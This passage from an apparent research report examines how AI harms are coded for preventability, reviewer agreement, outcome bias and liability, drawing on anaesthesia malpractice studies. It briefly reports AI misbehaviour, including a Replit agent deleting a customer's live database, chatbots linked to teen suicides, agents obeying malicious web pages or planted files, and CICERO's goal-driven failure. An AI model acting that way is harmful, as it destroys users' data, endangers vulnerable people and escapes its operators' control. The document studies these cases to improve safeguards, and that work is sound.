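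A review of the whole conversation would probably have raised concern. Whether anyone could have acted in time depends on who would have received the warning and how soon, and nobody can say with confidence whether their help would have prevented the death. The verdict for both crisis escalation and review of whole conversations is "cannot be judged".

This verdict reflects a difference from anaesthesia, where restoring a patient's oxygen quickly enough will usually protect the brain. No intervention is as dependable for a person in crisis, so the verdict is not an argument against either safeguard. Because the form records the three answers separately, a project could still count the deaths in which a safeguard would have given someone the chance to help.

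#### The school weapons detector

On October 20, 2025, software that searches camera footage for guns flagged a student holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore. Armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure in the model and listed the lack of human confirmation before the armed response as a contributing failure.

But people had checked the alert. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the order of events:

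| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | The software, made by a company called Omnilert, issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

The principal received alerts for information only. *What is Omnilert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert staff had also reviewed the images before forwarding them. Maryland's inspector general for education later found that someone who enlarged an image or played the video on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert, and that school procedures allowed cancelled alerts to reach the police as if they were still active.

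A reviewer who relied on Jiao and colleagues' summary would have recommended adding a human check, which the school district already had. The missing safeguard was a rule that police must ask whether an alert is still active before sending armed officers. Such a rule would almost certainly have prevented the harm. The people who checked the alert had found no threat 11 minutes before the principal's call, so police could have learned this from the safety office in time to avoid an armed response.

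| Case | Safeguard | Trouble revealed? | Time to act? | Harm averted? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almendralejo | Consent check on this app | Yes | Yes | Unknown; other apps | Cannot be judged |
| Almendralejo | Consent check on all such apps | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably preventable |
| Character.AI | Crisis escalation; review of whole conversations | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot be judged |
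| Weapons detector | Police must confirm that the alert is active | Yes | Yes | Yes | Preventable |

The district's response also shows why measures taken afterwards are a poor guide to what would have prevented the harm. Eight days after the incident, the district promised reminders about the protocol in annual training. Training might help, but a principal who cannot see the cancellation on a phone will not know to follow the protocol. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that the district said the inspector general's findings affirmed its internal review.

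Even a good confirmation step is hard to carry out well. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce 400 alerts and fewer than four calls. Staff who see so few real threats might start to cancel alerts too readily. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025, in which its software allegedly failed to identify the gun. Reviewers who look only at false alarms cannot tell how much harm an extra check would do during a real attack.

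In November 2026 students sued the district, the police department and Omnilert over the Kenwood incident, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for gun* (2026). Sworn testimony could establish whether the principal ever saw the cancellation, which is unclear from the public accounts.

### Counting the cases that nobody can judge

A project with many unjudged cases should publish a range as well as a single percentage. Take an invented example. Reviewers read 200 files, find enough information to judge 140 of them, and decide that a safeguard on the list would have prevented the harm in 56. The preventable share of the files they could judge is

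56 / 140 = 40%.

The share of all 200 files depends on the 60 that they could not judge. If none of those harms was preventable, it is

56 / 200 = 28%,

and if all of them were, it is

(56 + 60) / 200 = 58%.

This range is 30 percentage points wide because nobody could judge 30% of the files. The range in *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* was only about seven points wide because reviewers could judge nearly all the claims. Reading more files of the same quality would not narrow the project's range, which would still run from 28% to 58% with 2,000 files in the same proportions. But if the project obtained the system logs for 40 of the 60 unjudged files and could then judge all 40, the width would fall to 10 points, whatever the judgments were.

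Quoting the 40% alone would be risky, because it applies to all the files only if the unjudged cases resemble the judged ones, and they may well not. A company with poor safeguards may also keep poor logs, in which case the unjudged harms would be more preventable than average. But harms that build up slowly may be both hard to document and hard to prevent.

Kumar and colleagues did a similar calculation with real data, for a different question. An AI agent had acted in 380 of their records, and 33% of those involved actual harm. In some records it was debatable whether the agent had acted, and the share involving harm could be from 27% to 42% depending on how they classified these.

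None of these ranges allows for wrong judgements. If reviewers were too generous in 10 of the 56 invented cases, the lowest figure would be 23%.

### Whether a few safeguards could prevent most of the harm

The oximeter and the capnometer together covered 93% of the preventable injuries. If two AI safeguards did as well, a regulator or an insurer would know what to require. But the figure is less demanding than it sounds, because reviewers considered only monitoring devices. An AI project that listed only three closely related safeguards could easily report a similar figure for the best two.

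The best argument that such a pair might exist is an analogy with the oximeter, which reveals a shortage of oxygen whatever the cause. AI agents also go wrong for many reasons, such as misreading instructions, obeying a malicious web page or inventing a fact. But to do damage directly, an agent has to delete, send, buy or run something, and a control at that point could work whatever the reason for the mistake.

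Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. They surveyed 52 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and language models, and judged whether controls around the model, such as permission checks, output filters and sealed test environments, could have blocked or contained each failure. They concluded that these controls could have fully prevented 40 incidents (77%) and partly mitigated 11. The exception was Meta's AI system CICERO, whose failure they attributed mainly to the model's own goals.

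This is weaker evidence than the anaesthesia result. Ng and colleagues were arguing for these controls, and they acknowledge that the survey does not prove causation in each incident. They also counted an incident as preventable if any of several kinds of control would have worked, so the count does not show which kind would have helped.

Jiao and colleagues' cases point the other way. The controls that might have helped lay with the makers of image software in Almendralejo, with the designers of a chatbot in the Character.AI case, and with a school district and its police at Kenwood. They conclude that "no single intervention point covers all three". Their totals suggest the same. The two commonest failure modes, use that breaks the norms of its setting and malicious use, account for 626 of the 1,331 incidents. Even if one perfect safeguard existed for each, the pair would cover 47%, and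 a single safeguard is unlikely to deal with everything from a chatbot's choice of topics to a failure of supervision in a classroom. (This is only a rough guide, because a safeguard can also prevent harms coded under other failures.)

Perez's results vary just as much with the type of harm. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was legal in 92% of cases of economic harm but in only 20% of cases of physical harm. A monitor cannot supply a missing legal power. Among systems that acted with little supervision, the gap was usually technical, but the 30 technical gaps involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. A permission check that prevents an agent from deleting files would not help a car detect a lorry.

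A database could test the idea directly if reviewers scored every safeguard on every case. Suppose that, of the 56 preventable harms in the invented example, human approval would have prevented 22 and review of whole conversations 15, with five harms counted in both groups. Together they would have prevented 32, or 57%. Six safeguards make 15 possible pairs, and the best pair will look good partly by luck. The project should therefore choose a pair using half of the files and check how many harms it would have prevented in the other half.

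No single safeguard seems likely to stand out across all AI harms. The ASA studied one specialty, and even there the two monitors did little to prevent nerve damage. A review of malpractice across all of medicine would probably not have singled out the same two devices. AI harms are at least as varied as those in medicine, so a project would be more likely to find a safeguard as useful as the oximeter if it reviewed only coding agents, or only companion chatbots.

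## Testing whether reviewers agree and whether hindsight sways them

If two reviewers can read the same file and disagree about whether a safeguard would have prevented the harm, the verdict depends on who reviews it. Anaesthesia researchers measured how often reviewers disagree and how much the patient's outcome influences their verdicts.

### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree flatters them, because they would agree on some cases by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

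κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed if each had given the same mix of answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Posner, Caplan and Cheney (1996), in *Variation in expert opinion in medical malpractice review*, had 30 anaesthetists review 103 claims in pairs. Each reviewer decided independently whether the care had been appropriate. The pairs agreed on 62% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.37. Turning the formula round gives the agreement expected by chance:

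pₑ = (0.62 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.40

Random answers would therefore have matched on about 40% of the claims, and the reviewers covered only 22 of the 60 percentage points between that and perfect agreement. (If there had been only two possible answers, chance agreement would normally have been at least half. The lower figure suggests that reviewers also used a third answer, such as "impossible to judge".)

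On Landis and Koch's commonly used scale, a kappa of 0.37 is "fair". Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", and those above 0.80 are "almost perfect".

Weak agreement can matter a great deal to a preventability study. Suppose two reviewers each say that monitors would have prevented 31.5% of injuries, the share in the 1989 study. They would agree by chance on 57% of cases. If their kappa were 0.37, they would agree on about 73%, but both would say "yes" in only 18% of cases, and at least one would in 45%. A project could report any of these three percentages depending on how it treated disagreements. (The 0.37 is borrowed from judgements of care. For judgements about monitors, Cheney described agreement on individual cases only as poor.)

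### Why significant agreement can still be weak

An earlier study, *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), looks more encouraging. In it, 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 reports from a national database using a standardised process. They agreed significantly (P < 0.0001) on whether the care was appropriate, whether there had been human error, and what part better monitoring could have played in preventing the mishap. Their type of practice, years of work and previous reviewing experience made no apparent difference.

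A P value that small means chance is very unlikely to explain the agreement, but it does not measure how much the reviewers agreed. In the 1996 study, for example, reviewers agreed on only 62% of 103 claims, yet chance would produce that much agreement less than once in 100,000 attempts. With enough reviewers and reports, even slight agreement becomes highly significant. The 1988 result is therefore compatible with Cheney's account of poor agreement about monitors.

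Doctors outside anaesthesia also disagree. In *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996), 127 doctors produced 7,533 pairs of independent reviews of New York hospital records, judging whether medical care had injured the patient. The two reviewers disagreed completely in 971 cases (12.9%), more than the 757 (10%) in which both found such an injury. Even after statistical adjustment, one doctor found at least slight evidence of injury in 9.9% of cases and another in 43.7%.

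The doctors agreed most about wound infections and least about failures to diagnose or treat. This is a bad sign for judgements about AI safeguards, since a missing safeguard is also a failure to act. Unlike in the 1988 study, more experienced reviewers tended to agree more, so training might help.

Cooper reports that John Lunn, who spoke for a British national enquiry into deaths after surgery, told the 1992 meeting that the enquiry no longer looked for the "causes" of anaesthetic deaths because opinions varied too much.

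### How the outcome changes the verdict

When reviewers disagree at random, one reviewer's generous answers may offset another's strict ones, which limits the damage to the total, but a bias that all the reviewers share does not cancel out. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same conduct more harshly when the result was worse. It is a mistake because, as Baron and Hershey (1988) emphasised, people decide under uncertainty, and a good decision can lead to a bad outcome.

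In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) measured this bias in an experiment. They took 21 cases of injury under anaesthesia, from eight classes of complication, and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent.

The investigators randomly divided the versions into two sets, so that no reviewer saw both versions of a case. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. The reviewers had no written criteria and relied on their own idea of reasonable and prudent practice.

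Changing the outcome significantly changed reviewers' ratings of the care in 15 of the 21 cases. Ratings of "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury became permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury became temporary. The care was identical in both versions, so the outcome must have caused these shifts.

High agreement doesn't rule out hindsight bias, because reviewers can share the same bias. Cheney told the 1992 meeting that pairs of reviewers agreed only slightly about claims for temporary injuries but had fair to good agreement about permanent ones. This may simply be because reviewers tend to condemn the care when the injury is permanent.

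The experiment also casts doubt on the finding that the injuries monitors could have prevented were more severe than the others. For example, monitors might really have prevented 25% of the injuries in a set of 500 severe and 500 minor ones, with the same rate in both groups. If outcome bias led reviewers to call 40% of the severe injuries and 10% of the minor ones preventable, they would reach the correct total of 250, but 200 of those injuries would be severe. The apparent link between severity and preventability would come only from the reviewers' bias.

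Some of the link is probably physiological, but the 1989 figures cannot show how much. The larger payments in the preventable group cannot show this either, since insurers pay more for severe injuries anyway. The 1991 experiment cannot be used to correct the figures, because it measured the effect on judgements of care, and the effect on judgements about monitors could be larger or smaller.

### Agreement among people who code AI incidents

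The best figures on agreement for AI come from the study of harm to children. Jiao and colleagues compared two coders' answers on a random sample of 150 of the 1,331 incidents, before any differences were settled. For most fields they used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be read much like kappa, but it also works with more than two coders and with missing answers.

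Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. Kappa was 0.58 for the flag that marks a harm as a plausible worst case rather than a confirmed one. Krippendorff's convention is stricter than Landis and Koch's. Under it, only values above 0.80 support firm conclusions, and those from 0.67 to 0.80 support tentative ones. The result for failure modes is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but at the bottom of Krippendorff's range for tentative conclusions.

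The coders had particular difficulty telling a breach of a setting's norms from a failure to comply with rules or regulations. Together, those two failure modes account for 625 incidents, or 47% of the total, so the ranking of failures could change considerably with different coders. Safeguards for the two might also differ, since a regulator can enforce an existing rule but not an unwritten norm.

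Other projects have published less. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report, without giving a figure, that clearer definitions and examples reduced but did not remove the variation between people applying CSET's harm taxonomy. They attribute part of the variation to the coders' different cultural and personal experiences, which better definitions are unlikely to change.

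The working group behind AIAAIC's taxonomy used alpha mainly to find bad definitions. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes software that calculated alpha for each incident, so that the group could discuss the contentious ones and revise the definitions. The group made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. This process seems a good way to develop a form, but people who have spent weeks arguing over its definitions will probably agree more than newcomers would.

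Perfect agreement can also be misleading. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the paper's author and an engineer at Meta independently sorted 20 AI incidents into classes of failure and agreed on all of them (kappa = 1.00). Two of the incidents involved invented legal advice or citations. Both coders classified these by their consequence, legal liability, although anyone looking for a safeguard would have wanted them classified by their mechanism, a model making things up.

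Coders can agree and still be wrong about the facts. Two people who read only a short summary of the false gun alert at Kenwood High School might both have recorded that nobody checked it, although three people had. Using a second coder reveals unclear definitions and careless reading, but not errors in the source both coders used.

None of these studies measured whether people agree on which AI harms are preventable. The closest evidence is that Perez's two language models agreed roughly 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible, and that figure is not corrected for chance agreement.

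### Language models as coders

Language models already classify much of the AI Incident Database, because people cannot keep up with the number of reports. Mylius (2025) describes the original system in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet first summarised each incident and assigned it to categories. In a separate step, the model rated the severity of each kind of harm, using a structured list of the harms that left out the original reports' commentary, which had contributed to errors.

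Spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few were much further off, sometimes because the reports were sparse or inconsistent. The tracker that displays the results now covers 1,600 incidents, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* cautions that nobody has completed a systematic validation.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot for such a validation. Two experts independently classified 10 incidents and then agreed on consensus labels, which the researchers used to assess eight models. The experts' independent classifications showed limited agreement. Their kappa for severity was only 0.31, even when weighted to give partial credit for close answers, and their kappa for the level of risk under the EU AI Act was 0.56.

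Several models did at least as well as the experts on severity, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk level. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse the models' errors and propose clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' agreement on all five classifications.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because the researchers improved the instructions using the same 10 incidents they tested them on. They plan to set aside other incidents for later checks. The comparison also favoured the models, because it measured them against the experts' consensus but measured the experts against each other. Suppose the two experts agree on six incidents out of 10, and the consensus matches each expert on two of the other four. Each expert then matches the consensus on eight incidents. A model that matched it on six would equal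 the agreement between the experts but do worse than either of them.

Mengesha and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the model as one more rater. The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the human raters judged whether incidents matched a precise question about injuries from self-driving vehicles or about chatbots and self-harm. On average, the model agreed with people better than they agreed with each other, but each question had only three or four human raters. The model also did worse than people at deciding whether a vehicle incident involved the right kind of event, where its average kappa with people was 0.51, against 0.80 between people.

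An older test had the opposite result. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people tagged five AI security incidents, and their sets of tags overlapped by 71% on average, while ChatGPT's overlapped with theirs by about 55%.

| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle injuries (Mengesha and colleagues) | Kappa 0.56 | Kappa 0.69 |
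| Chatbots and self-harm (Mengesha and colleagues) | Kappa 0.68 | Kappa 0.81 |
| Severity of harm (MIT AI Risk Initiative) | Weighted kappa 0.31 | At least as high for several models |
| EU risk level (MIT AI Risk Initiative) | Weighted kappa 0.56 | Below 0 for four models; at least 0.56 for Opus 4.6 with revised instructions |
| Security tags (*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*) | Overlap 0.71 | Overlap about 0.55 |

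Raw accuracy is harder to interpret than kappa or alpha. In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo identified what organisations had done to repair a harm with 87% accuracy, measured against human labels for 200 AIAAIC incidents. But if an action is present in 10% of incidents, a model that always answers "absent" is right 90% of the time. A project should publish kappa or alpha for each field, along with the number of incidents used to calculate it.

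Newer models will probably classify incidents better than the ones in these tests, but this will be hard to show while the experts who supply the correct answers agree with each other at a kappa of 0.31.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Written criteria

The anaesthetists in the 1991 experiment had only their own judgement to rely on. A project can write down what counts as a "yes". For example, reviewers could answer that a safeguard would have revealed the trouble only if the file contains a signal from before the harm that the safeguard measures. Two reviewers may still disagree about whether a message showed distress, but they will be looking for the same thing.

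Cheney thought anaesthesia needed practice guidelines for this reason, and recognised that they were expensive to create. AIAAIC's taxonomy took dozens of people hundreds of hours. Under strict criteria, reviewers can also agree because they are all applying the same bad rule, so someone should check a sample of their verdicts against fuller evidence, such as system logs.

#### A second and third reviewer

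Two people can review every file independently, with a third to settle disputes. If they disagreed as often as the reviewers in the 1996 study, 200 files would need 400 readings plus 76 by the third reviewer, or 476 instead of the 200 needed for a single review. The Closed Claims Project used a method that takes less work. An investigator checked each volunteer's judgements of cause and care, and referred some claims to a second investigator. This catches mistakes, but a checker who has seen the first answer isn't reviewing the file independently.

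A project that cannot have every file reviewed twice could have a second person review a random sample. Fifty files would be too few for a precise result, since the true value behind a measured kappa of 0.37 could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.6. With 150 files, the range narrows to about 0.24 to 0.50. The project should keep the reviewers' original answers after settling disagreements, because the final verdicts alone don't show how uncertain they were.

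Language models make it much easier to have each incident read several times. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes a system in which three models independently classified 6,639 incidents, with split votes marking the ambiguous ones. A project could send the ambiguous incidents to human reviewers. They would also need to check some of the unanimous classifications, since models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

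#### Hiding the outcome

AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, advises against telling reviewers who classify diagnostic mistakes how the patient fared. It notes that radiologists who know the outcome read chest X-rays differently from those who don't.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers is only partly possible in a preventability review. Reviewers can decide whether a safeguard would have revealed the trouble, and whether anyone could have acted in time, without knowing how the case ended. But they need to know what the harm was to judge whether the action would have prevented it. They could therefore answer the first two questions from a file that stops just before the harm, and then read the rest. The form should not let them change their earlier answers.

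Preparing the shortened files is slow and involves choices about what to leave out. News reports are especially hard to shorten because they usually begin with the outcome. Reviewers will also guess that any case in a database of harms ended badly. Mixing in some records of ordinary use would make that guess less reliable and show how often reviewers see danger in a conversation that did no harm. For chatbots, a project could take these records from public collections of user conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

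#### Altered cases

A project can measure outcome bias in its own reviewers by repeating the 1991 experiment on a small scale. It could write two versions of a case like the Replit deletion, one in which the customer recovers all the data within an hour and one in which the data is lost for good. Half of the reviewers would receive each version among their ordinary files. If more of the reviewers who read about the permanent loss said that a technical lock would have stopped the deletion, the difference would be bias, because the lock acts before anyone knows whether the data is recoverable.

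By a rough calculation, the project would need about 45 judgements of each version to have a good chance of detecting a shift of 30 percentage points, and about 400 for a shift of 10. Small projects could therefore detect only a large bias. They would also have to tell reviewers in advance that some files were altered, keep those files out of the published counts, and avoid famous incidents that reviewers would recognise.

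The same test is much easier to run on a language model, which can read both versions of hundreds of cases in separate sessions without remembering the first. However, the model may recognise a famous incident from its training data. Any project that uses a model to judge preventability should run the test before publishing results.

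## Attributing an AI harm to developers, deployers and users

The ASA's reviewers usually knew whose conduct they had to judge. An anaesthesia claim concerned one patient and a clinician who had stayed with that patient throughout and charted events as they happened. Physiology limited the possible explanations, and the profession had a rough idea of what a competent anaesthetist would have done. An AI harm can involve a developer, a deployer and a user who have never communicated, and the reviewer may have little more than one party's account.

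### Fault in the operating theatre

Even in anaesthesia, fault was easier to find in some kinds of case than in others. In the Closed Claims Project's cases of death or permanent brain damage from 1986 to 2000, reviewers judged the care less than appropriate in 64% of respiratory events but only 28% of cardiovascular events. The anaesthetist's degree of control explains this gap better than outcome bias, which can't easily account for it because the injuries were equally severe in both groups. An anaesthetist places the breathing tube and runs the ventilator, whereas a heart attack during surgery may come from disease the patient already had.

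This is a fair way to judge an anaesthetist, but it can leave out people who made earlier decisions. If a hospital had refused to buy a capnometer, a verdict on the anaesthetist's care would not cover that decision.

Pierce (1986), in *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology*, argued that mishaps usually have several causes and compared them to the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, which The New York Times had traced to design flaws, poor maintenance, gaps in training and operating errors. Anaesthetists likewise worked with obsolete machines, badly arranged controls and separate alarms that staff tended to ignore. Pierce added that some patients die of their disease or of an unusual reaction, without any error.

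The usual reply to this argument is that individuals do make mistakes, and some make more than others. Keenan and Boyan, whose hospital review Pierce cites, identified a specific anaesthetic error in 75% of the cardiac arrests due to anaesthesia. If reviewers blamed the system for all these errors, nobody would find out which anaesthetists needed retraining. Pierce accepted part of this and proposed that insurers consider charging higher premiums to anaesthetists with repeated mishaps. The two sides disagree more about blame than about prevention, because an alarm protects the patient from both a careless anaesthetist and a faulty machine.

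### What makes AI harms harder to attribute

#### Several parties contribute to one harm

According to Leung and colleagues, an AI loss can begin with a model's output, a malicious prompt, a hacked tool, a supplier's failure or a person's decision to trust the system. Often several are present. Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's database after Jason Lemkin had set it a task. Replit had supplied the agent and given it access to live data, and another company may have supplied the underlying model.

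Asking whether the harm would have happened without a given party shows only that each one contributed. Without the model there would have been no command, without the access the command would have failed, and without the user there would have been no project. The test does not establish how much each contributed, or which of them should have acted differently.

Sidhu and colleagues also note that evidence of an incident may be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and the applications that use a model's output. Where several AI agents work together, their memory systems may not keep enough information to trace which one started the problem. Reviewers may then blame whichever party they can identify, which in a news report is usually the deployer or the user.

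#### There is no settled standard of care

Anaesthesia's standards were less settled in 1986 than they look now. Pierce reported that well-qualified anaesthetists disagreed about what to monitor routinely, and that at least three organisations had issued written standards only in recent months. But the closed-claims reviewers had all trained in the same specialty as the people they were judging, and did the same work.

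No comparable group exists for AI. There is no customary number of questions an airline should try on a chatbot before putting it on its website, and a reviewer who has built chatbots for banks may expect far more testing than one who has built them for shops. Reviewers can fall back on the general legal duty to take reasonable care, but they will interpret it differently.

#### People misuse AI on purpose

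Anaesthesia injuries are rarely deliberate, but many AI harms involve someone who wanted to cause them, like the students in Almendralejo who used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The students were plainly at fault, but this doesn't settle whether the app's maker was too. A hospital that leaves its drug cupboard unlocked may share responsibility for a theft, and the case against the maker of an app sold for undressing people in photographs is much stronger.

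If the form has room for only one responsible party, coders will probably enter the wrongdoer. A database built that way would list many malicious users but few of the companies that could have stopped them.

#### Psychological harm has many causes

Nobody can measure how much a conversation with a chatbot contributed to a breakdown or a suicide, whereas a capnometer can show whether a patient's lungs are being ventilated. Illness, family trouble and events at school may also have contributed, and the person might have come to harm even without the chatbot.

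A chat log can be a better record than an anaesthetic chart. A complete log contains every word that both sides wrote, with the times, so a reviewer can see whether the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to offer help. The reviewer still has to infer what effect this had. A coder should therefore record what the chatbot did as a fact, if the log supports it, and its contribution to the harm as a separate judgement. The OECD's distinction between a direct cause and a contributing factor is useful for that judgement.

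#### Models change after the event

Investigators can set aside an anaesthesia machine and test it, but a company may replace an AI model within days, often because of the complaint a reviewer later wants to investigate. Unless someone has kept the old version, nobody can find out how it would have responded to the same request.

Keeping the old version only partly solves the problem. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a reviewer may have to repeat the request many times. If a preserved model gives a harmful answer in three of 100 attempts, the fault is real but rare. To blame a particular update, the reviewer would also need the version before it. If that version gives the harmful answer just as often, the update was probably not the cause.

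#### One defect can harm the customers of many deployers

A flaw in a widely used AI model can cause losses at many companies at once. Leung and colleagues consider this the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers, and Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such harms among the field's open questions.

Whether a database counts harms or the faults behind them can reverse its findings about who is responsible. Suppose a developer's faulty update causes chatbots at 60 companies to harm one customer each with a dangerous answer, and another 40 companies each harm one customer through a separate mistake of their own. The developer is responsible for 60 of the 100 harms but only one of the 41 faults, or about 2%.

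Both figures are correct. The 60 is needed to work out how much harm a single repair would prevent, and the 41 to work out how many companies have to change their practices. A database can supply both if it gives each fault its own ID number and links every resulting harm to it.

### The Agent Incident Registry

One database, the Agent Incident Registry, does record what part the AI played in each event. It contained 487 records on AI agents and related systems when Kumar and colleagues closed it to new entries on 5 September 2026 for their analysis. They disclose that their employer, the software company Anaconda, sells agent-security products, and that this conflict of interest could have affected what they collected and how they coded it.

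The search covered 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. It produced 602 candidates, of which 115 were merged as duplicates. Each remaining record is assigned one of four causal roles.

| Causal role | Records | Records with actual harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| The AI was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person acted on the AI's output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
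| Somebody only drew a response from the AI | 2 | 0 |

The 86% probably reflects what people report. Someone who follows bad advice and loses money may complain, but someone who notices the mistake in time has little to tell a journalist or a court. Most of the records describe weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated without hurting anyone, so the 33% does not mean that a third of agents' actions cause harm.

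Kumar and colleagues marked the causal role as debatable in 113 records (23%). For example, if a system fetches a harmful file that no person chose to open, they code this as the agent's action, but another coder might regard the AI as the target of whoever planted the file. When all the debatable records are excluded, 100 of the 315 cases in which the agent acted were harmful (32%), almost the same as the original share.

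The share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42% if the debatable labels are wrong in a consistent direction. For the lower figure, Kumar and colleagues moved the debatable harmful records out of the "agent acted" group and the debatable harmless ones into it. For the higher figure, they did the reverse. The events were the same in both calculations, so the 15-percentage-point range comes entirely from uncertainty about who or what acted. It doesn't include ordinary coding mistakes, which are hard to estimate because the second reviewer could see the first one's labels.

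The registry also gives some idea of how often an outsider is to blame. No attacker triggered the event in 77 of the 124 harmful cases in which the agent acted, but 43 of those 77 involved physical machines that do not use generative AI. Of the 81 harmful cases involving generative AI, 44 came from attacks, 34 had no attacker, and three came from researchers' work. Whether misuse or malfunction looks like the bigger problem therefore depends on whether those physical machines are counted.

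Even when the agent acted, the responsibility could lie with the developer for training it badly, the deployer for giving it too much access, or the user for asking for something reckless. Knowing the agent's level of access to its tools would help a reviewer decide between these, but that level is unknown for all 487 records.

### How courts have assigned responsibility

Courts must decide cases even when the technical cause is unclear. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada held a deployer responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

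Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that someone who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page stating that passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 in total, applied for the reduction and was refused.

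Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

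Moffatt v. Air Canada was easy partly because there were only two parties. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision does not discuss a developer. If another firm had supplied the chatbot, the airline might have had a claim against that firm, but Moffatt's own claim did not depend on this. The decision establishes that Air Canada had to pay Moffatt, but not whether a person had scripted the wrong answer or a language model had generated it.

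American cases about chatbots and suicide are harder. The mother of the 14-year-old who died after using Character.AI sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including one that treated Google as the maker of a component. McGregor notes that the case has since been settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death or how to divide responsibility between the companies. A coder should not read the settlement as proof of fault, since companies also settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

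McGregor also describes a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. In one, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old blame ChatGPT for his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that he had misused the product. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer, so the dispute is mainly about the product and its user. A suit over a companion chatbot built on another firm's model would add a dispute between deployer and developer.

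### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

Product liability depends on whether a product was safe enough, which avoids some of the difficulty of deciding what a careful developer would have done. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends this approach to software, including AI. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless.

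The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that a correction moved this date one day earlier. The old rules still cover older products, so courts may have to decide when a chatbot launched before that date has changed enough to count as a new product.

Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 states had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn, but some states looked likely to miss the deadline.

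#### Dividing liability between companies

Under European Union rules, the manufacturer of a finished product is liable for a defective component that it built in or allowed to be built in. The component's maker is also liable unless it can prove that the defect came from the finished product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. If a company builds a medical chatbot on another firm's model and the model is defective, both may be liable. The model's developer may escape liability if it can prove that the chatbot's design caused the defect.

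A deployer can also count as a manufacturer if it presents a product as its own by putting its name on it, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others.

When two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either. Suppose a court awards €100,000 and the deployer pays it all, then recovers €70,000 from the developer in a second case. A database that recorded only the first payment would attribute the whole harm to the deployer, even though the deployer ultimately paid only €30,000.

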